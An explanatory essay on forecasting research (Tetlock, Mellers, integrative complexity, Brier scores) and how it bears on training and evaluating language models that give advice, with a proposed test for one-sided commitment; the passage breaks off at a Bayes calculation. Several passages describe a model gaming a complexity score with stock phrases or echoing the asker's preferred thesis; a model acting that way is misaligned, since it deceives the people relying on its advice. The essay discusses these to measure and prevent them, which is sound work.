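# Training language models to weigh several views on open questions

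## Single-thesis and integrative reasoning, and how forecasts are scored

People ask language models for advice on business strategy, public policy and the likely course of events. Many of these requests are open questions, meaning that nobody can check the answer when it is given, and sometimes nobody ever can. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how human experts handle such questions. They have found ways to describe an expert's style of reasoning and to score an expert's forecasts, and anyone who trains or judges a language model that gives advice needs both.

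Suppose a Dutch cargo bicycle maker is deciding whether to start selling in the United States next year, and asks two advisers, Anna and Ben. Anna reasons from a single thesis, that American cities are turning away from the car. She says that cities are building bicycle lanes, parking is getting more expensive, and young families are putting off buying a second car. She concludes that the firm should enter the market soon, before its competitors do.

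Ben grants that thesis some force. However, he says, the shift may stop at a handful of cities, and buyers there may want cheap bicycles more than good ones. Of ten European makers that tried the same move, three were making money after three years. The new lanes make him slightly more hopeful than that record, so he puts the chance of a profit within three years at 35%, recommends a trial in two cities and names the sales figure that would justify going further. (The firm, the record and the odds are all invented.)

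Anna explains the case by one main idea and fits the evidence to it, which is called single-thesis reasoning. Ben weighs several partly conflicting ideas and combines them into one judgment, which is called integrative reasoning. Anna may still have found the one thing that matters about cargo bicycles, and if the venture thrives, her answer will look wiser than Ben's. To test whether people who reason like Ben do better over hundreds of questions, researchers have to recognise each style and score the answers.

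### Hedgehogs and foxes

The two styles are usually called hedgehog and fox, names that come from literary criticism. In *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin borrowed a line from the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Berlin's hedgehogs relate everything to a single central vision, while his foxes pursue many ends, which may be unrelated or even conflict. He classed Dante as a hedgehog and Shakespeare as a fox. Berlin warned that the division becomes artificial if pressed, and his essay is largely about Tolstoy, who doesn't fit it. Berlin took him to be a fox by nature who believed in being a hedgehog.

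In *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, a new edition of a 2005 book), the psychologist Philip Tetlock took the distinction between hedgehogs and foxes, which had been applied to authors, and applied it to forecasters. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Foxes, Hedgehogs, and Forecasting*, the book describes hedgehogs as people who extend their one big idea into new domains, lose patience with those who fail to see it, and feel confident about their long-range forecasts. Foxes distrust grand schemes, combine information from many sources and have modest expectations of their own foresight. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), added that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes "however", and that hedgehogs were much readier to call an outcome certain or impossible. The two groups overlapped, so most people are hedgehogs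 or foxes by degree. In Tetlock's data, foxes forecast better by a modest margin.

Berlin described the fox's thought as scattered and moving on many levels, with no need to connect the things it considers. Tetlock's fox has to make a forecast, so it must combine what it knows. This difference matters for advice, because a chatbot that lists six considerations for the bicycle firm without combining them is a fox only in Berlin's sense and leaves the firm with roughly the same decision to make.

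Tolstoy's case also suggests that people can misjudge their own reasoning style, which matters for how it is measured. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants in a forecasting tournament about world politics. Their hedgehog–fox measure was a single question that explained Berlin's two types and asked participants to place themselves between them on a five-point scale. Tolstoy, as Berlin describes him, would have placed himself wrongly. An alternative is to score what people write instead of asking them about their style.

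### Integrative complexity

Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how far a text recognises different perspectives (differentiation) and connects them (integration). *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (2009) assigns a 1 to a text that does neither, and a 3 to one that draws on at least two distinct dimensions of judgment without connecting them. Higher scores require connections. A text gets a 4 if it only implies them, a 5 if it spells out simple ones, and a 7 if it explicitly works through complicated interactions or trade-offs. Anna's advice would score about 1, and a list of pros and cons that doesn't connect them would score 3, regardless of its length.

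*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, gives two real examples of forecasters' reasoning about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster pointed to launches in May, saw no sign of a slowdown and expected more tests, if only because the regime liked to annoy its opponents. An automated scorer gave this rationale 1.5. Another forecaster reasoned that missile tests in 2017 had led President Trump to negotiate and that North Korea might try the same again if neglected, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China. This rationale, which concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely, scored 4.

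These scores measure the structure of the reasoning, not whether the conclusion is true. They also combine two kinds of complexity, which Karvetski and colleagues scored separately. Dialectical complexity comes from weighing opposing views, while elaborative complexity comes from giving more reasons for one view. If Anna added ten more reasons to enter the American market, each with its own supporting detail, her elaborative complexity would rise even if she never mentioned the case for staying at home.

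Karvetski and colleagues cite earlier work by Conway and colleagues in which people who wrote with more dialectical complexity held less confident and less extreme views, while those who wrote with more elaborative complexity held more confident and more extreme ones. Forecasters on world politics are more often overconfident than underconfident, so Karvetski and colleagues expected only dialectical complexity to predict accuracy. The distinction is at least as useful for language models as for people, because a model can write five fluent paragraphs supporting one idea as easily as a single paragraph, and a reader may well mistake them for a thorough weighing of the question.

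### Several hypotheses, good odds and a careful tone

Ben considers rival explanations, states a probability and sounds measured, and it is natural to treat these as one virtue. They come apart easily.

An adviser can consider several hypotheses and still give bad odds. For example, an adviser might set out four accounts of the American bicycle market but always put 90% on a favourite that turns out to be true half the time. Considering more hypotheses can even make forecasts worse. Tetlock had experts work through scenarios of possible futures before making their forecasts. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit them, and their scores did not change. The foxes' scores got worse because, according to the blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, they gave too much consideration to inherently unlikely possibilities.

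A forecaster can give accurate probabilities without weighing rival hypotheses or sounding careful. Suppose an adviser knows only that three in ten ventures of a certain kind succeed, and answers "30%" to every firm that asks about one. Those answers will be accurate for as long as that success rate holds, even though the adviser has only one idea and never says "perhaps". That idea is a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens.

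Some advisers only sound cautious, as in "The American market could prove challenging, though it may offer opportunities." No outcome could count against this sentence, which hedges without giving a probability. Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, with or without a stated probability. It can also be added to a single thesis without changing the advice. Anna might say she "tends to feel" that cities are "perhaps" turning away from the car, and still give exactly the advice she gave before. Tone seems to be weak evidence of an adviser's skill. Karvetski and colleagues measured how often forecasters used tentative words such as "maybe" and "seems". The correlation with accuracy was 0.17 in one set of tournament data and 0.03 in the other, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the second set, the training that made forecasters more accurate was associated with fewer tentative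 words.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The everyday notion of "good odds" covers two properties. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so a single 35% forecast for the bicycle firm is neither well nor badly calibrated, whatever happens.

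Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it. *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of Tetlock's book, calls such a forecaster a fence sitter. Gardner and Tetlock count weather forecasting among the best-calibrated professions, but they write in Cato Unbound that beyond about a week you might as well flip a coin. A meteorologist can still answer a question about a day next month with the seasonal average. That answer will be well calibrated but useless for choosing between two weekends.

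The Brier score reflects both properties. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If Ben gives the venture a 35% chance of success and it fails, he scores 0.35² = 0.1225. If it succeeds, he scores 0.65² = 0.4225.

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the chance of success for the same ten ventures, five of which succeed. The first gives every venture a 50% chance. The second gives 80% to five ventures, four of which succeed, and 20% to the other five, one of which succeeds. The third sorts the ventures into the same two groups but gives them 100% and 0%.

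| Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | perfect | none | 0.25 |
| 80% for the promising five, 20% for the rest | perfect | good | 0.16 |
| 100% for the promising five, 0% for the rest | poor | good | 0.20 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the fence sitter in this example because telling promising ventures from doubtful ones improves the score more than overconfidence worsens it. With less accurate sorting, the fence sitter would do better. If only three of the five promising ventures and two of the others had succeeded, the forecaster who says 100% and 0% would average 0.40.

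Forecasting papers report squared-error scores on two different scales. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so a 75% forecast of something that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² for "yes" plus (0 − 0.25)² for "no", or 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 2. Most papers on language models count only the gap for "yes", which gives the same forecast 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecasters in the 2015 study averaged 0.30, which converts to 0.15 on the shorter scale. A reader who took 0.30 as a score on the shorter scale would wrongly conclude that they did worse than a person who answers 50% to everything, who would score 0.25.

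Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because some questions are easier than others. One tournament included a question on whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or stronger would strike anywhere in the world within about five months. A forecaster with no skill could answer 2% and score a nearly perfect 0.0004 if none occurred. Mellers et al. and Karvetski et al. therefore compared each forecaster's scores with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

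What makes the Brier score attractive for training, as well as for grading, is that it is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term on the right depends only on the belief. The first is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises it to 0.25.

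Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so claiming certainty gives a better expected score than honesty.

### Reinforcement learning, and why open questions are hard to reward

Scoring rules matter for language models because developers use scores to train them. A model first learns to predict the next word in text. Developers then typically apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to many prompts. A program that checks results, a human rater or another model gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the high-reward ones more probable. This reinforces whatever tends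 to accompany a high reward, whether or not anyone intended to reward it. If the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, "certainly yes" and "yes, 60%" receive the same reward, so training does not push the model to state its confidence accurately. A reward built from a proper scoring rule can do this.

Neither reward can be computed without the right answer, which for open questions may come late or never. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, even questions written to resolve stayed open for 109 days on average and for as long as 418. If the bicycle firm follows advice to stay at home, nobody finds out how it would have done in America. A single outcome can also favour the worse forecaster. If the venture succeeds, Anna's near-certainty gets a Brier score close to 0, which is better than the 0.4225 for Ben's 35%, although 35%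 may have been the best possible estimate. Only an average over many comparable cases corrects this, and strategic decisions seldom come in large comparable batches. Much of Ben's advice, such as the trial in two cities, isn't a probability, so the Brier score can't grade it.

Developers can fall back on rewarding advice that looks good to raters, but a model can then learn to write "however" without weighing anything. Human advisers have long worked under similar conditions. Mellers and colleagues note that delayed, misleading or missing feedback restricts learning. Tetlock (2007), in the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, used the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" for the setting in which political advisers of left and right explained away their failed predictions about the Soviet Union.

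## What forecasting tournaments show about thinking style and accuracy

Advisers can explain away a failed prediction more easily if they never put a number on it. Tetlock therefore asked experts for probabilities on questions whose answers would later be known. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock write that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. One question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), the project mainly asked about the next one to five years, and experts answered questions inside and outside their fields.

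### Experts, chance and simple statistical models

Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee, and with several kinds of formula. The simpler formulas predicted more of the same for each case. The most elaborate, called autoregressive distributed lag models, predicted a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the results on a composite score, where higher is better:

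| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Foxes forecast better than chance and hedgehogs worse, and the two groups combined did slightly better than chance, a less dramatic result than the popular version. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and they deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimps guessing at random. But experts did struggle to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

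Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Timidity alone would not explain this, because a forecaster who stays near the average avoids large errors, which improves calibration but not discrimination.

In the table, foxes scored 0.040 more than hedgehogs, but the best statistical models scored 0.055 more than foxes. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, while the best models averaged 47%. Someone who needs an inflation forecast would therefore gain more by fitting a model than by thinking like a fox. But these models need a long run of comparable data, which our bicycle firm doesn't have, and Gardner and Tetlock warn that even sophisticated algorithms tend to work well until they fail.

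Tetlock looked for anything that correlated with accuracy rather than setting out to prove that foxes are better, and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the distinction came out of the data. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left–right ideology did not predict accuracy. More famous forecasters were slightly less accurate. A pattern found by searching through many variables may be partly due to chance, so it needs testing on new forecasters.

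The same caution applies to the book's oddest result. Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, as expected of experts, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. One explanation is that knowledge gives a hedgehog more ways to defend the big idea. An economist with a theory of currency crises can find a supporting detail in any country's accounts, but has no theory to protect when asked about an election in Nigeria. This explanation is consistent with another finding, that hedgehogs with extreme political views did far worse than moderate ones, whereas extremity made little difference among foxes. But the explanation was proposed after the fact, and the difference it explains is between subgroups in a sample of 280 people.

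If this is right, a language model's broad knowledge would not protect it from being one-sided. Because language models know something about almost every field, a model that settled on one thesis could always find facts to support it. Tetlock's data can't show whether this happens in a machine, but they are a reason not to assume that a better-informed adviser is less one-sided.

### A larger test, with a weaker link to style

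In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, launched a forecasting tournament between five university groups. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers worked in the group that won the first two years. Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed 743 participants from that group who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. The tournament posed 199 questions, such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011.

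Accuracy was a stable trait. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation, on average, on the remaining questions. To see whether thinking style helped explain these differences, the researchers correlated each person's error with a range of measures. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that people who scored higher on a measure tended to be more accurate, because the researchers measured error.

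| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (updating) | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Self-rated hedgehog style | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |

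Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's prior beliefs. Need for closure is the wish to reach a conclusion quickly and be done with ambiguity. The study used these two traits and the hedgehog question to measure thinking style, and all three are at the bottom of the table.

If the measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters will be more accurate about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The one who updates more often will be more accurate about 66% of the time.

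Mellers, Stone and colleagues call only one of their three style measures significant, actively open-minded thinking. By convention, a correlation is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With about 742 people, chance would produce a correlation as large as the 0.09 for the hedgehog question about 1.4% of the time. The researchers report a test statistic of 2.51 for open-mindedness, and a correlation of 0.09 would give about 2.46. Unless a large share of participants skipped the hedgehog question, the evidence for the two results is about equally strong. The study does not show that open-mindedness matters and being a fox does not.

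The hedgehog figure has a different problem, the quality of the measure. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of what predicts forecasting skill, notes that Tetlock's earlier work used a self-report scale with several items. The tournament used one question. The paper describes a five-point answer scale but lists scores from 1.9 to 6, which a single answer could not produce. It also concludes that participants saw themselves as slightly more hedgehog than fox. Something in the scoring or the description is probably wrong, so this figure is less trustworthy than the others.

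Random measurement error does little to explain why the correlations between thinking style and accuracy are weak. Such error pulls correlations towards zero, and psychologists correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The open-mindedness questionnaire had a reliability of 0.65 and the accuracy scores 0.88, so their correlation of −0.10 becomes about −0.13. If the hedgehog question had a reliability of 0.5, its correlation of 0.09 would become about 0.14. The correction doesn't help if people misjudge themselves systematically, as Berlin thought Tolstoy did, because their answers will still look reliable.

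The study could have underestimated how much open-mindedness matters in the wider population, because its sample included so few closed-minded people. Participants averaged 5.91 out of 7 on the open-mindedness scale. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, and on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers they averaged 2.10 out of 3, close to the 2.18 average of students at MIT.

However, intelligence may explain part of the small correlation. When the researchers included intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork in the same regression, open-mindedness no longer made a significant contribution. It made a small one (−0.07) in a fuller model that added updating and deliberation. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared psychological traits in a later tournament and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

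The strongest association in the table, −0.49 for updating, is the easiest to misread because people who update often make more of their forecasts late, when forecasting is easier. An election, for example, is easier to forecast the day before the vote than three months earlier. When Mellers, Stone and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Updating is valuable to anyone who can come back to a question, but a person who asks a chatbot once whether to enter the American market, and then acts, gets the equivalent of a first forecast.

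### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski and colleagues scored the explanations that forecasters gave for their forecasts instead of relying on self-ratings. They ran the first explanation each person wrote on a question through software that rates integrative complexity and its dialectical and elaborative parts. Their preprint, published in a journal as *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), covers two datasets.

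The first dataset has 27,507 explanations from a 2019 tournament, written by 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers measured how far each person beat or fell short of a consensus forecast made on the same day, so a positive correlation here means greater accuracy. Dialectical complexity (weighing opposing views) correlated with accuracy at 0.20, the use of comparison classes at 0.18, and elaborative complexity (giving many reasons for one view) at 0.11.

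The second set covers 69,263 forecasts from four years of the project that Mellers and Tetlock ran. Accuracy correlated with dialectical complexity at 0.28 and with comparison classes at 0.32. These higher figures are harder to interpret because they pool people who worked alone with people in teams, and untrained people with trained ones. They also include the superforecasters, the top performers of earlier years, whom the project placed together in elite teams. Superforecasters account for about 13% of the yearly records. They were more accurate than everyone else and wrote longer explanations, so including them raises the correlation between accuracy and almost anything that grows with length. In the 2019 data everybody worked under the same conditions, so 0.20 and 0.18 are the better estimates of the correlation between style and accuracy. The second set also overlaps with the tournament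 years that Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

Length is also a problem in the 2019 data, because a 15-word explanation has no room for two perspectives and a connection between them. Word count correlated above 0.70 with the comparison-class score and all three complexity scores, and at 0.12 with accuracy. Perhaps accurate forecasters put in more effort and write longer explanations, which score higher on complexity because of their length.

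If word count correlates at exactly 0.70 with each score, a rough calculation from the reported figures gives the correlation with accuracy among people who write equally long explanations. It would be about 0.16 for dialectical complexity, 0.14 for comparison classes and 0.04 for elaborative complexity. Controlling for length would therefore preserve most of the correlation between accuracy and weighing opposing views, but remove about two thirds of the correlation between accuracy and adding reasons for one view. This is consistent with the researchers' own test, in which dialectical complexity and comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did, and elaborative complexity did not.

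If a wordy model and a terse one were scored this way, the difference in their scores would still mostly reflect the length of their answers. In the larger data set, an extra hundred words was associated with a rise of about 0.6 points in dialectical complexity on the seven-point scale, while being a superforecaster was associated with a rise of 0.09 points at a given length.

The comparison-class score comes from a classifier trained on pairs of explanations, one with a comparison class and one without. The classifier relies on words such as "year", "last", "average" and "highest", and its scores often differ from human ratings, with a correlation of 0.52. The scores still tracked accuracy better than forecasters' own reports did. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. The ticks correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for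 the classifier's scores, and the two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29. People's written explanations seem to be a better guide to their reasoning than their reports about it, which is a reason to judge models, too, by their answers rather than by asking them how they think.

### From a correlation to a training method

Accurate forecasters tend to weigh opposing views and look for comparison classes, but these correlations don't establish that training a model to write this way will make it more accurate. In their review, Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the relationships as "correlational, not causal" and say that they are more useful to people who organise tournaments than to forecasters who want to improve.

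A tournament organiser only has to select forecasters, so if people who write "however" are more accurate on average, the organiser can recruit them without knowing why. Training a language model changes the forecaster itself, and a trait that helps to identify good forecasters may not improve a bad one who acquires it.

A style of writing can improve a forecast only if it moves the odds in the right direction. Suppose a trainer rewards Anna for dialectical complexity. She adds a paragraph on the case against entering the American market, explains how it bears on her thesis, concludes that the thesis still holds, and gives the same odds as before. Her complexity score may rise from 1 to 5, but her Brier score can't change.

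Several other things could explain the correlation. Intelligent people may both forecast better and write more complex explanations. People who care about the tournament may read more, think longer and write with more care. Knowledge of the subject may also improve both the forecast and the explanation. Someone who has followed North Korea for years knows about the sanctions, the food aid and the Chinese pressure, and so can write about how they interact. In each case, teaching someone to write the same kind of paragraph would leave out whatever made the forecast good.

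Some evidence suggests that open-minded people are more accurate because they gather more information. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open minded thinking*, had people estimate uncertain quantities and varied how much control they had over the amount of information they collected first. Of the traits measured, only open-mindedness predicted performance. Open-minded people collected more information, and people who collected more did better. This evidence is correlational, but if it describes the real mechanism, imitating an open-minded tone without looking anything up wouldn't make a model more accurate.

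Karvetski and colleagues also averaged each person's scores over all their questions before comparing people, so their result concerns differences between forecasters. It doesn't show that the same forecaster does better on the questions where he or she writes a more complex explanation. Forecasters might even do worse on those questions, because people may write the most about the questions they find hardest. Someone training a single model needs to know how a change in one reasoner's style affects accuracy, which a comparison of hundreds of people can't show.

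*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which tournament participants were randomly assigned to receive training in probability or no training, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to use comparison classes, average estimates from several sources, extrapolate trends and watch for errors such as overconfidence.

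Training and teamwork both made forecasts more accurate. On forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life in the first year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. Trained people working alone scored 0.36, untrained teams 0.33 and trained teams 0.30. Training improved calibration and discrimination, and its benefits lasted through a season of eight or ten months. The benefits of both training and teamwork remained after the researchers accounted for when people forecast and how often they updated. Because the researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, intelligence and motivation can't explain the differences. They can explain part of the superforecasters' lead, since the researchers chose the superforecasters for their past accuracy.

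Better forecasting methods can still do worse on particular questions. One question from September 2011 was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as less time remained. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, so a developer who judged the training by this question alone would have rejected it.

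The experiment shows that a package of advice made people more accurate, but not that the style of their explanations caused the improvement. Karvetski and colleagues found that the interventions changed people's writing only slightly. Among explanations of the same length, training raised dialectical complexity by 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, and teamwork raised it by 0.08. Their model for telling trained from untrained individuals ranked a random explanation from a trained person above one from an untrained person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The change in writing may have been a by-product of the training. For example, someone who learns to look up how often coups succeed will forecast better because of that information, and will also mention the past more often.

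A direct test would randomly assign some people, or some copies of a model, to weigh opposing views before giving a probability. Everyone would get the same information and write explanations of equal length, and their forecasts would be scored. None of the studies described here did this. The closest in Tetlock's book is the scenario exercise, which pushed experts to consider more possibilities and made the foxes' forecasts less accurate.

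A human forecaster may settle on a number first and justify it afterwards. A language model produces each word based on the words before it, so an argument written before the probability can influence the probability. Training a model to weigh opposing views could therefore change its forecasts more than the same training would change a person's. Researchers have to score the forecasts to find out whether the change is an improvement.

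### From three months to twenty-five years

Tournament questions also gave forecasters faster and more frequent feedback than most strategic decisions do. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters saw their Brier scores throughout, compared themselves with others on leader boards and had many chances to learn from mistakes. A firm that decides where to build a factory waits years for a single result.

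In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked small groups of forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which borders would change. By 2022 they could score all the answers using Brier scores, which run from 0 to 1, where lower is better. On nuclear weapons, people who had worked on the subject professionally had better average scores than the others, at 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, at 0.097 against 0.092. Predicting twenty years further ahead increased errors on both topics, adding about 0.04 to the score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders.

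The results suggest that some questions remain partly predictable for decades and that expertise helps with some of them. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 (four of them nuclear specialists) and 34 in 1997. Most importantly here, the researchers had no measure of thinking style, so the study can't show whether foxes keep their advantage over 25 years. Among these studies, the longest-range evidence on that point still comes from the original project, whose questions ran to five years.

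Older long-range forecasts can't easily fill the gap. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, notes that vague wording makes forecasts hard to score, and that this is often worse at long range. Advice on strategy is often even vaguer than these forecasts.

The fox's advantage might grow as forecasts look further ahead, because a single thesis has more time to go wrong. It might also shrink, because over 25 years a slow force such as an ageing population may matter more than the many short-lived influences that a fox is good at noticing. A hedgehog who picked the right force could then win easily, but it is hard to know in advance which force that is, and a hedgehog who picked wrong would do terribly.

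The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound, gave a limited defence of hedgehogs that doesn't depend on the time horizon. He argued that people in an economy know the theories about it and respond to one another's plans, and that trying to capture all of this ends in a muddle. In policy debates, he thought it better to use a simple picture and a few principles that show what tends to happen when other things stay equal. Cochrane has a point about explanation, since someone who wants to know what a rent ceiling does to the supply of housing may learn more from one clear mechanism than from six qualified ones. But a city about to impose a ceiling has to act while other things are changing, and it also needs to know how large the effect is likely to be. Tournaments score only the probability, so an adviser who explained the mechanism well but estimated the probability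 badly would get no credit for the explanation.

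## How to measure one-sided commitment in a model's advice

Tournaments grade forecasts once the answers are known. Someone who trains a model to give advice needs to find out sooner whether it commits to a thesis more firmly than the evidence allows. A model may be overcommitted if it barely changes its thesis when the evidence turns against it, or if it picked up the thesis from the wording of the question. A firm opinion alone doesn't show overcommitment. If the bicycle firm has no cash, an adviser is right to flatly rule out opening an American warehouse.

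This four-step test is a proposal that borrows from research on human forecasters, and nobody should rely on it for language models until it has passed the check at the end. The early steps need few resources but can easily give misleading results. The last step takes months because the events it depends on have to happen first.

### Step 1: Score the text for rival views

AutoIC, the software Karvetski and colleagues used, scores dialectical and elaborative complexity separately and is free for academic researchers, according to the University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity*. The dialectical score is the one to use, because a longer list of reasons for one view can raise the elaborative score.

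AutoIC scores text using a dictionary of more than 3,500 words and phrases. A text starts at 1 and gains points for wording that usually accompanies complex reasoning, such as two points for "on the other hand". It can't get above 3 without phrases that signal a connection between views, such as "integrated with". In the developers' original tests, AutoIC's scores correlated with those of trained human scorers at 0.46 for single paragraphs and 0.82 for whole documents, so an evaluator should compare averages over many answers rather than individual scores.

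Even a dictionary's average scores need checking. *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with Glass-box Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the accuracy of dictionary methods varies widely between datasets and that they often perform badly when compared with human coding. A dictionary that works on political speeches may fail on a chatbot's prose. Before trusting it, an evaluator should have two people score a couple of hundred of the models' answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote which, and compare their scores with the software's.

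Length also needs controlling, because longer explanations score higher. The simplest way is to ask every model for about 300 words, then use a regression to remove the effect of any remaining differences in length. Relying on the regression alone is riskier when one model writes 100 words and another writes 900, because the correction then depends on a guess about how the score grows with length over that range.

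This step doesn't measure whether the rival view affected the advice. Anna could pass it without changing her odds. People respond similarly to this kind of grading. In the last year of the tournament that Mellers and Tetlock's group won, the organisers told some forecasters they would be judged on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to an explanation, compared with 16 for the training itself, but improved accuracy by less than half as much as the training did. A model trained to raise its AutoIC score could do it with a few stock phrases. One safeguard is to ask a human reader what would change in the recommendation if the rival view were deleted. If nothing would, the high score means very little.

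### Step 2: Reverse the question

The evaluator asks the model how likely the bicycle firm is to make a profit in America within three years, then asks in a fresh conversation how likely it is *not* to. The two answers should add up to 100%. If the model's answers are 70% and 58%, they imply two different chances of a profit, 70% and 42%, a gap of 28 points.

A second pair of prompts asks the same question but changes what the asker seems to want. In one, the board is leaning towards entering the market, and in the other it is leaning towards staying out. The board's preference is almost no evidence about American demand for cargo bicycles, so the thesis and the probability should not change. A model's answers vary even when the prompt is identical, so the evaluator should run each version about ten times and compare the difference between the averages with the usual variation between runs.

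If the model tells a keen board that cities are turning away from the car, and a reluctant board that Americans will never give up their cars, its thesis came from the prompt. A reader who saw only one of these answers couldn't tell. But the step can't detect an adviser who gives everyone the same advice, so Anna passes even though she would tell any board to enter the market.

Failing the first pair of prompts isn't always a sign of one-sidedness either. In the scenario exercise that made foxes less accurate, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Collins reports that their probabilities added up to 1.0 when the question was simple, but to 1.58 on average, and 2.09 among foxes, when Tetlock divided the possibilities into many detailed scenarios. People who readily see how something could happen seem to overrate each possibility as they consider it. A model could do the same,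 giving 70% to a profit and 58% to no profit. That is a serious fault in a forecaster, but it is nearly the opposite of single-thesis reasoning. The two pairs need separate scores because a model that overrates whichever outcome the question names will fail the first, while a model that sides with the asker will fail the second.

A model could pass both tests by answering 50% every time, or by learning to ignore everything the asker says about the firm. Some prompts should therefore include information that ought to change the answer, such as a signed order from an American retailer. If the model gives the same answer with and without the order, it is ignoring relevant information.

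### Step 3: Supply evidence against the thesis

Suppose a model is 70% confident that American cities are turning away from the car. The evaluator then shows it a survey in which car ownership among young urban families has risen for three years running, a result four times likelier if the thesis is false than if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds on the thesis by one quarter:

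$$\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{7}{12}$$

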